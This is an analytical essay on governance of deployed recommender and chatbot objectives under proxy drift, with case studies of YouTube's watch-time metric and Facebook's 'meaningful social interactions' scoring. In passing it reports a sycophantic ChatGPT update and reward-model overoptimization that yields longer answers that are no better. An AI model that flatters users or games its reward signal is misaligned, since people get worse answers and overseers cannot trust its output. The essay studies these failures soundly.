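# Who may change what a deployed AI system optimizes once its metric has drifted

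## How a deployed system's objective is set, and what it means to change it

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos or articles a person sees next. Engineers often tuned early ones to show whatever a user was most likely to click, because clicks were easy to count and seemed a fair sign of what people wanted. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts that these systems rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the article's quality. Yahoo and Facebook, among others, turned to dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the recommendations. Facebook and Flipboard also trained classifiers on hand-labeled clickbait. But a company that moves from clicks to time spent in the app may get less clickbait and more addiction, which is harder to measure.

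The intended outcome is what the organization wants from the system but usually cannot measure directly, in this case good articles. The proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome, in this case clicks. The objective is whatever engineers train or tune the system to maximize, including the weights they give to its parts. It can be one proxy metric or a blend of many. Proxy drift occurs when the proxy metric and the intended outcome diverge while the system is in use.

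When a deployed system's metric drifts, product teams, safety teams and executives often disagree about who should decide how to respond. They disagree partly because a large system's objective is set in several places, and different people control different ones.

### Where the objective sits

Most commercial recommenders share a design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) lay out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for a given user. Ranking comes next. Machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on, and a formula turns those estimates into a single score:

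score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wn·pn

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and each w is a ranking weight that sets how much that action counts. X (formerly Twitter) uses this sum for its main feed. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions and gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so posts likely to provoke them rank lower. Facebook's point values for comments and reactions, part of its later "meaningful social interactions" metric, were the same kind of weight.

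Changing the weights on predicted likes and replies can reorder posts without retraining a model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites figures showing that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in Twitter's 2023 release. Suppose the models give a pleasant photograph a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, and give a quarrelsome opinion a 4 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. With a like worth 1 and a reply worth 27, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the opinion scores 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31, so the opinion ranks higher. With the same predictions but a reply weight of 5, the photograph ranks higher, 0.11 to 0.09. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 7.5.

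Changing the objective can therefore be as simple as editing a setting. When Twitter published its code in March 2023, the code did not include the weights. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that engineers adjust the weights often, so the company stores them apart from the code and had to publish them separately. X's 2025 release has 30 weights, each with a default of 0.0, and Bekavac and Mayer found that X withholds the values it uses. The permitted ranges are public. Twenty-two of the weights may take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so whoever controls the configuration can turn a reward for an action into a penalty. The settings can also differ between experiment groups, so the system may optimize different objectives for two users at the same time.

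People also decide what such a system pursues in places other than the weights. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes an "optimization stack" with four levels. The top level is system design, where people choose which actions to predict, what data to collect and how heavily each prediction should count. The second is accuracy optimization, which trains the predictive models to forecast the chosen actions correctly. The third is value optimization, which happens every time a user opens the feed, when the system computes each candidate's score and shows the highest. The bottom level is outside the software, where users and producers adjust their own behavior to get what they want from the system.

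A team can work for years on the accuracy of its models without bringing the system any closer to the intended outcome. Ovadya and Thorburn point out in a footnote that accuracy is judged against something measurable, such as a video's watch time, which is already a proxy. If a model predicts the wrong action, improving its forecasts makes the system better at pursuing that action.

Teams set the weights when they design the system, often by experiment. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a changed version and compares them with the rest. A team tries new weights and launches the change if it raises the team's goal metric, the number by which the company judges the team's success. The goal metric is supposed to represent a company goal, such as growth or user satisfaction. An executive who replaces the goal metric therefore changes what the recommender will come to maximize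 without changing any weights directly, because the team will then launch different weights. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues lists this method, favoring launches that improve a chosen top-line metric, as one of three common ways to adjust a recommender. A company can also add a new target to the models' training, or promote and demote items directly as it serves them.

A chatbot has no feed to rank, so its objective is set during training. *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's post-mortem from May 2025, describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behavior, as ranking weights do in a feed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses chatbot responses from live traffic to train a reward model that predicts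 whether a user will give a response a "love" reaction. It then trains the chatbot on this prediction together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. It also uses the same reward model to forecast whether a change will please users, so a flaw in that model could distort both the training and the check on the training. Retuning a chatbot is slower than retuning a feed because the weighting is built into the model itself, and a company that regrets it has to train again or bring back an earlier version.

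### Why a proxy drifts

The best-studied cause is over-optimization. A proxy metric can be written as M = G + D, where G is the true goal and D is the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. A system that searches for high values of M will find items with a high G and items with a high D, and the mix at the top of the list depends on how often extreme values of D occur. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law's effect depends on the tail of D's distribution. The paper defines a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further becomes useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when D is long-tailed, meaning that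 very large errors are not so rare.

Their proof assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which is seldom plausible for a real feed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both quantities have light tails. For a heavy-tailed discrepancy, they constructed an example in which over-optimization does occur. A company will have difficulty seeing the discrepancy's tail in ordinary data, because a correlation between metric and goal that holds for typical items can fail for the extreme ones a strong optimizer selects. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is hard to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up.

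Chatbots have a version of this problem too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length. Training a chatbot against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

Once creators learn which reactions a feed rewards, some also adapt by making what Ovadya and Thorburn call engagement-bait, content that is built to draw reactions and is often misleadingly sensational. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, classifies this gaming as "adversarial" Goodhart. The metric may have been a decent guide when the company adopted it, but using it as a target made it less reliable.

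A change in who uses the product can have the same effect, even if nobody games the metric. In an example from the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, if older users read more slowly than younger ones, dwell time overstates older users' satisfaction. An aging user base would then raise the metric without any rise in satisfaction. The synthesis also notes that what people consider important changes over time, so the intended outcome can move away from an unchanged metric.

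The remaining cause is dilution. If an objective has two equally weighted signals, adding a third of the same weight reduces each original signal's share from a half to a third, even though its weight hasn't changed. OpenAI gave an explanation of this sort for the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but that it believed they had together weakened its primary reward signal.

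Of these causes, dilution is easier to trace because it follows from a launch, which has a date and people who approved it. A user base ages gradually and without anyone's approval, so a team that waits for someone to propose a bad change will miss it.

### The four steps of a decision

A vocabulary for who does what in such decisions comes from economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large corporations survive even though the managers who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions. They broke the decision process into four steps:

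- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out the approved ones;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiating and implementing a decision, which the same people usually do, and "decision control" for ratifying and monitoring it. They hypothesize that organizations whose managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions separate decision management from decision control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. Managers who approve and evaluate their own proposals are more likely to act against the interests of the residual claimants (shareholders, in a corporation), who do bear those consequences.

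Separation has a price, because the knowledge that a decision needs is costly to pass on. Where one or a few people hold all of it, Fama and Jensen argue, it is efficient to let them both manage and control. The remedy for abuse in that case is to restrict ownership to the decision-makers and to people close to them, as in a family firm. They call such organizations noncomplex, and size is a poor guide to which ones they are: a mutual fund can be large and noncomplex, while a small research university is complex because its knowledge is spread among many people. A platform with separate ranking, integrity and advertising teams looks complex by this test. (An integrity team works against misinformation, abuse and similar harms.)

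A change of ranking weights fits the scheme. A product team proposes and tests new weights, someone with authority over launches approves them, engineers update the configuration, and someone monitors the metrics afterwards. Monitoring is the weak point because product teams typically choose the metrics, according to the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, so they control part of how their own work is judged. If the chosen metric has drifted, monitoring will show success. An independent reviewer using the same dashboard would have much the same problem. Separating monitoring from the proposing team would therefore require a second source of evidence that the team does not control, such as user surveys or human raters. A related problem, discussed with the ways of dividing authority, is that a person with the formal right to decide may depend on the proposer for information.

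Fama and Jensen designed their argument around the owners' money, which limits how far it applies here. A feed that keeps people scrolling against their better judgment may serve shareholders very well. In that case, separating management from control will do nothing for the users, even if it works exactly as the theory describes. The four steps help identify who held which part of a decision, but they don't determine whose interests the ratifier should serve.

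### Halting and redefining

"Authority over the objective" can mean either of two rights. The power to halt is the right to block a launch or restore an earlier version, but not to choose a new objective. The power to redefine is the right to choose what the system optimizes from now on. In Fama and Jensen's terms, someone with only the power to halt can refuse to ratify a change, or can undo one in response to monitoring. To redefine the objective, a person must be able to get a new one both proposed and approved.

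Companies already build a limited power to stop launches into their routines. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes an imaginary news service that wants more political diversity in its recommendations. Its team develops a diversity metric, changes the ranking, runs A/B tests and may find that engagement has fallen. Internal stakeholders then negotiate over whether the gain in diversity is worth the loss. If the change is kept, the team sets a guardrail metric, a number that later changes may not worsen beyond a set limit, so that another team does not undo the improvement by accident. The guardrail can stop a launch, but it does not determine what the feed should optimize instead. The synthesis also does not specify who decides if the negotiation fails. At that point a company needs escalation, a set route for passing a disputed decision to people with more authority.

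How much the power to halt helps depends on why the proxy drifted. It works well against dilution, because the company can go back to the version before a bad launch. It does little about an aging user base, because the earlier version was tuned for people who now make up a smaller share of the audience. Producers who have learned to write for the metric will keep doing so after the company restores last month's weights. In the last two cases, someone has to choose a new objective, and a safety team with only the power to halt can do no more than keep the old one.

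The power to veto changes also gives a reviewer influence over the objective. Blocking a change keeps the present objective running, with whatever drift it has accumulated, and a reviewer who blocks every proposal but one has in effect chosen that one. Where weights are stored in a configuration file, a series of small adjustments, each too minor for a launch review, can also add up to a new objective that nobody approved. This is a reason to require approval for the cumulative change in the weights as well as for each launch, though doing so would slow the routine tuning that these systems depend on.

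### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see little of this. Stray and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, regret in their 2022 synthesis that there is "little public documentation of the actual processes" by which companies build values into large recommenders. Their account draws on their own experience and does not describe any particular company or product, so it is good evidence of what practitioners consider normal but not of what any one firm did in a given dispute.

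Published code gives only a partial view of what a deployed system optimizes. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running system depends on something the public cannot inspect, including the production values of the ranking weights. The release therefore shows which reactions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. It also goes out of date quickly. Elon Musk said in March 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has had two substantive updates since it first appeared. Even a complete and current list of weights would not show who chose them, who objected, or who had the right to overrule the objection. For that, outsiders depend on leaked memos, companies' own post-mortems, court findings and press reporting.

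## YouTube replaces views with watch time in 2012, and later revises it

In March 2012 YouTube began ranking recommended videos by watch time instead of the views they were likely to bring. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who proposed the change, has since described it in interviews and on the company's blog, and John Doerr covers it in his 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. Accounts of the switch therefore rely largely on the recollections of someone with reason to call it a success, though YouTube also published an explanation in 2012. The evidence of watch time's failings comes mostly from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed staff.

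### What ranking by views rewarded

Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. That year the company launched a machine-learning system built to maximize views, its main measure of success at the time. Views rose sharply, but Goodrow told Tandon of Businessworld that when the team looked at individual viewing sessions, some with more views seemed to be the worst experiences.

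In one session, a user searched for a boxing match. The top result looked like the fight from its thumbnail, but the video showed someone talking about it. The user clicked on four such videos, leaving each within a minute, before finding the real one. The system counted every click as a success, so it recorded five views where a better ranking would have produced one. If the user had watched each of the four videos for 45 seconds and then the full twelve minutes of the fight, those four would account for only three of the fifteen minutes of watch time.

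In 2012, YouTube similarly told creators that its old ranking had favored videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people engaged, and it gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example.

### Approving a fall in the company's main number

Goodrow proposed watch time to YouTube's leadership by email in September 2011 and took six months to persuade them, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which summarizes Doerr's account. (OKRs, or objectives and key results, are a system for setting company goals.) Shishir Mehrotra, YouTube's technical leader, was helping Goodrow replace the hundreds of objectives that teams wrote each quarter with a few set from the top. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *How to find — and keep — true North*, host Reid Hoffman credits Mehrotra with leading the team that moved YouTube from clicks to hours. Salar Kamangar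 ran the company at the time. In his interviews, Goodrow does not name who gave final approval. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the head of a product team initiated the change and the leadership ratified it. None of these accounts mentions a safety or integrity team.

YouTube made the switch on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20 percent in one day. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Some creators called to report that the site was broken. One had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and worried about paying the mortgage.

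Goodrow was reassured that as many people visited the site as before and that total watch time was rising. By May the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. If that average is time per view, part of the rise came from losing a fifth of all views, all of them very short, which would raise the average by almost a quarter even if nobody watched for longer. The actual rise was far larger, but it also covers a year of other changes. The number of visitors is a better check because neither the old objective nor the new one rewarded visits directly.

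A launch that cut views by a fifth would fail any A/B test in which views were the goal metric, so a team following the ordinary launch process could hardly have made this change. It required people with authority over the goal metric, who could accept the fall in views because they were also changing how the company judged success.

The switch also suited the business because, as Goodrow acknowledged, longer viewing gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. Watch time was as easy to count as views, and it began to rise at once. Creators outside the company bore much of the immediate loss. YouTube did give up a flattering public comparison. It had announced 4 billion daily views in 2012 and had released no newer figure by 2015, when Facebook was reporting about 4 billion of its own and counting any video a user saw for three seconds.

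### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 Mehrotra told YouTube's annual leadership summit that the company would aim for a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. The summary of Doerr's account describes this as a tenfold increase. But YouTube reported over 4 billion hours a month that year, or about 130 million a day, so the target was seven or eight times the starting level.

YouTube kept the goal when Susan Wojcicki took over in 2014. It was then a third of the way there, according to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg News investigation in the Daily Herald. Wojcicki told Doerr that the goal gave the technical staff "a North Star." The company reached the goal in October 2016.

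Teams had their own shares of the target, including separate ones for the main app and television viewing. According to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, another summary of Doerr's chapter, staff sometimes accepted a loss of watch time, but only after calculating its size. In 2016 they made 150 changes that each had an effect of about 0.2 percent. If all were gains and compounded, they would total roughly 35 percent.

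In 2012 YouTube told creators that more viewing was a signal that people were happier with what they found. Mehrotra later said on the podcast that the billion-hour goal had "an obvious flaw," because it left open whether watching that much YouTube was good for people. Goodrow similarly wrote in a later post for YouTube that "not all watchtime is equal," and described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

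The engineers who improved YouTube's ranking left the choice of metric to the product division. Paul Covington, a senior Google engineer, co-wrote a 2016 paper on the neural network behind YouTube's recommendations. When someone at a conference the following March asked how engineers decide what outcome to aim for, Covington called it "kind of a product decision." An engineer who doubted watch time would therefore have had to persuade the people who had set it as the target.

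### The warnings and the response

Bloomberg's reporters interviewed more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left, most of them unnamed. They said its leaders were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings for fear of reducing engagement. One employee wanted to stop recommending videos that fell just short of breaking the hate-speech rules, and another wanted to track their popularity in a spreadsheet. Both were told, in effect, not to make trouble.

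Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, described a similar proposal on the record. Before leaving the company in 2016, he suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but not recommend them. Watch time would have remained the objective for the videos YouTube still recommended. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down. In January 2019 YouTube adopted much the same rule for what it calls borderline content.

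In February 2018, a video that called victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations there to vetted news sources. Management rejected this idea too. Bloomberg's source did not know why, but said YouTube was trying to speed up the growth of news viewing at the time.

In October 2017, Wojcicki proposed paying creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no ads. Sundar Pichai, her superior at Google, rejected the plan. Two people familiar with the exchange said he did so partly because he feared it would worsen filter bubbles, in which people increasingly see what they already believe. Another person attributed the rejection to the complexity of the payments. Pichai's decision kept YouTube from tying creators' pay more directly to engagement,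 but it did not change what the recommender optimized.

A YouTube spokeswoman disputed Bloomberg's account, denying that Wojcicki was inattentive or that the company put engagement above everything else. She said YouTube had spent two years working on its content problems. In late 2016 it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to the recommender, with inputs that included shares, likes and dislikes, and since 2017 it had recommended videos using a "responsibility" metric that included satisfaction surveys, she said. The company declined to describe either measure in more detail, so outsiders could not judge how much each affected the ranking.

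Accounts also differ on how far watch time favored extreme videos. According to two people familiar with the episode, one employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement matched that of music, sports and gaming. A person close to the executives did not recall this. Goodrow wrote that YouTube had found no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos got relatively few views. But borderline videos could be no more engaging on average and still hold a small group of people for hours. Goodrow also cited independent papers that found recommendations were not steering viewers toward extremes. By then YouTube was demoting borderline videos, so studies of the revised system would not show what the earlier one did.

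Goodrow's post also gives reason to doubt that the executives had as much to lose as they feared. After YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. This is one result, reported by the company, about one kind of material. It is also the easy case, because a demotion that raises the goal metric doesn't require anyone to approve a loss.

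### Quality watch time

In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics over the previous two years. One tracked all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time," was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people watching. YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate it. The company declined to comment on the new metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

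Goodrow's post describes a similar measure, "valued watchtime." YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time only if the rating is four or five. Most people do not answer a survey after every video, so a model predicts what they would have answered. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. This tests whether the model can predict the ratings of people who answer surveys, but not whether people who ignore surveys would answer the same way, or whether a high rating means that the video was good for the viewer.

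Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, described the last of these problems to Bergen and Shaw. Fans tend to reward the channels they like. The five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also coordinate to dislike a video, as they did with YouTube's own 2018 year-in-review video to protest the company's policies. Goodrow conceded that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but said YouTube still does not want to recommend it. The company therefore relies on human evaluators for such material, and their judgments train a model that can override the engagement signals. People at YouTube have to decide which topics to handle this way.

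Incentives built around watch time also made it harder to replace. Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to set staff pay as well as to build software. People whose pay depends on a number have a reason to discount evidence against it, and when a whole company shares the target, their colleagues have the same reason. The new measurements also affected search results, advertising and creators' income, so any revision would hurt some people outside the company, as the 2012 switch had. One former senior manager told Bloomberg that staff had been so absorbed in hitting their goals that they may never have looked beyond them. The spokeswoman's dates fit this account, since the company added its "social responsibility" measure in late 2016, around the time it reached a billion hours. But the US election was also drawing attention to misinformation then, and we can't separate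 the two causes from the dates alone.

Pay linked to the share price does not in itself give an executive a reason to keep any particular metric. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports that Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, told jurors in February 2026 that Goodrow's compensation had climbed with the company's share price. Such an incentive would have favored the 2012 move to watch time, which promised more advertising revenue, but it would discourage a later move that reduced viewing. The 2012 change replaced one easily counted number with another that was better for the business. Quality watch time was harder to define, and Bergen and Shaw warned that it could slow the growth of advertising revenue.

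### What YouTube says it optimizes now

At the trial, Lanier showed Goodrow company documents in which viewer engagement was a priority. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" and that the aim was to give people the most value. In March 2026 the jury found YouTube and Meta negligent in the design of their platforms and assigned YouTube 30 percent of the responsibility (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026, *Measuring Risk II*). YouTube said it would appeal.

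Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive since 2023, gave a similar answer in an interview that month, *What Is YouTube Doing to Us?* (2026). Asked whether the goal was for people to spend even more of their waking hours on the site, he said YouTube measures itself by whether viewers "are satisfied by their experience." YouTube lists two goals for the algorithm on its current help page for creators, which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction."

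YouTube aims for long-term satisfaction but still needs proxies for it. On another help page, it lists eight main signals. One is satisfaction surveys, which are meant to capture "satisfaction, not just watch time." Another is watch history, which YouTube relies on primarily when it fills the homepage. On the page for creators, YouTube adds that watch history includes how long people watch and how much of each video. Neither page gives the signals' weights, so the recommender could still depend mostly on watch time despite the stated goal.

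## Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions," or MSI, a metric that awarded points for likes, comments, shares and similar responses. The company's researchers soon began collecting evidence that MSI also rewarded anger and misinformation, and its integrity team proposed corrections. Facebook adopted some, weakened others, and took more than a year to accept one that turned out to have no measurable effect on how much people used the site.

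Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which 17 news organizations obtained. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents in the collection. Employees wrote them for one another at the time, so they are less affected by hindsight than the recollections about YouTube. But they often record that a proposal failed without naming the person who rejected it, and many are public only through passages reporters chose to quote.

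### Why Facebook adopted the metric

Facebook said publicly that it made the change for its users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively consuming media on Facebook, particularly video, was not as good for people as interacting with others. He changed its product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family, and he predicted that people would spend less time on the site as a result.

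Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2021, described a second reason that the company had publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Posts of people's own words or photographs had been declining for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook built its new metric around an explanation for the drop that it could not confirm. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the question had ended up suspecting video and other professional content.

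Facebook also built the metric quickly. According to Metz's October 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the News Feed team chose meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also examined experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. A weight based on these experiments could be high for reactions that kept people posting but that they did not value much.

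Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked limited because Facebook's note on it did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done significant research and had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. She also said MSI was no "sea change," since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

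### What the points rewarded

In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). The two reports disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz lists them at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list some at 5 and others at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a stranger's significant comment earned 9 points.

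Facebook used this scale both to judge the News Feed team's success and to arrange the feed to produce as many points as possible. MSI was therefore a goal metric, and it also became an objective once models predicted each action for each user. The scale did not distinguish friendly interactions from hostile ones, so a five-word insult could earn the same 30 points as a five-word condolence.

An invented example shows how much a post's score depended on the weights given to reactions. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph, a 2 percent chance of giving it a "love" reaction and a 1 percent chance of leaving a significant comment. The user has a 5 percent chance of liking a politician's attack on an opponent, an 8 percent chance of giving it an "angry" reaction and a 1 percent chance of leaving a significant comment. The table gives both posts' scores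 under the reaction weights Facebook used at different times, leaving out the multiplier for closeness.

| Reaction weights | Photograph | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions 5 (at launch) | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.75 |
| All reactions 4 (later in 2018) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| All reactions 1.5 (2020) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Love 2, angry 0 (from September 2020) | 0.54 | 0.35 |

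The posts swap places when the reaction weight falls below 2.5. But if the attack had a 2 percent chance of drawing a comment, it would score 0.65 even with the angry reaction weighted at zero, and would still rank above the photograph. Comments counted for so much that a post could do well just by starting an argument.

The new metric helped with the decline that had worried Facebook. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a November 2019 research note that Metz cites lists time spent looking at News Feed among the numbers that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook. If time in the feed rose, the change was less of a sacrifice than Zuckerberg had suggested.

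### Warnings from users, publishers and parties

The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes an employee's early warning that the weights could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait by favoring "controversial" posts. A colleague answered, "It's possible."

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. This was close to a direct check on the intended outcome, since the respondents were the people whose well-being the change was supposed to improve. However, the surveys do not identify the cause. Publishers were losing traffic at the same time, and some users may have missed the news and videos that the new ranking pushed down.

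That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the feed was rewarding divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." One of his examples was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti had a commercial interest, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists still cited his complaint in a memo about the metric's "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

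A separate internal study in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and concluded that some would exploit it. A few publishers had noticed what the metric rewarded and the rest had a reason to copy them, which is an early stage of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

In an internal report dated April 1, 2019, two Facebook researchers described complaints about the algorithm change from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Facebook employees discussed the report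 on the company's internal network, where one commented that the Spanish findings made their "heart cringe."

The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and a party that has become nastier has a motive to blame someone else. Nobody has published a count of the posts. Still, the same complaint came from several countries, and it matches what one would expect from the points. Evidence from outside the company is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 study of posts by local American parties. According to the study, the change may have doubled the shares of Republican posts compared with Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, but the researchers could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

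Facebook could change the objective quickly when the damage appeared in its own usage figures. In April 2018, three months after the launch, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had shifted the balance in 11 countries toward less MSI and more video. This partly reversed the policy of favoring interaction over passive viewing, and Metz mentions no dispute about it. The integrity team's proposals took much longer.

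### Downstream MSI and the Stepanov memo

Facebook's ranking included a component called "downstream MSI," which ranked a post higher in someone's feed if models predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank well for a user who had little interest in it because it might prompt interactions among strangers. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

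In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others on the integrity team later focused on downstream MSI. In their early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The team working on these problems wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Its leader, Anna Stepanov, presented this idea and several others to Zuckerberg and described the meeting to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz, who quote the memo, do not report how large a loss in MSI would have been material. The memo is Stepanov's account of what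 Zuckerberg said.

The limit to civic and health posts mattered most outside the United States because Facebook's classifier missed many civic posts in countries the company considered at risk of violence, and those posts kept their downstream boost. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post written after the civic and health launch, describes this problem. The societal violence team therefore planned to test removing the downstream component for all content in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the US.

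The team planned to run the test on 4 percent of users for a month. One percent would be a control group, and the other 3 percent would be divided among three measures: removing the predicted downstream shares, lowering posts that had traveled down a chain of reshares, and slowing posts that were moving quickly down such a chain. The team preferred these measures partly because they did not require judging individual posts and so were easier to defend. It intended to use them only in crises, but it still planned to evaluate them by their effect on MSI and on sessions (the number of times people opened Facebook), as well as on inflammatory content and misinformation.

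### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016 and began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017, though it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes." It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking like and signaled a stronger response. The weight also promoted a new feature, a practice Merrill and Oremus found elsewhere in the documents. Live video, which Facebook was also promoting, could count for up to 600 times the normal weight.

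In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation and on low-quality news. That July, employees began to circulate a proposal to count several emojis as one like or as nothing. A version from late 2019 would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. That version depended on whether senior people were comfortable with giving different emotions different values. Someone stopped its worldwide expansion at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out." The documents do not identify who made the decision.

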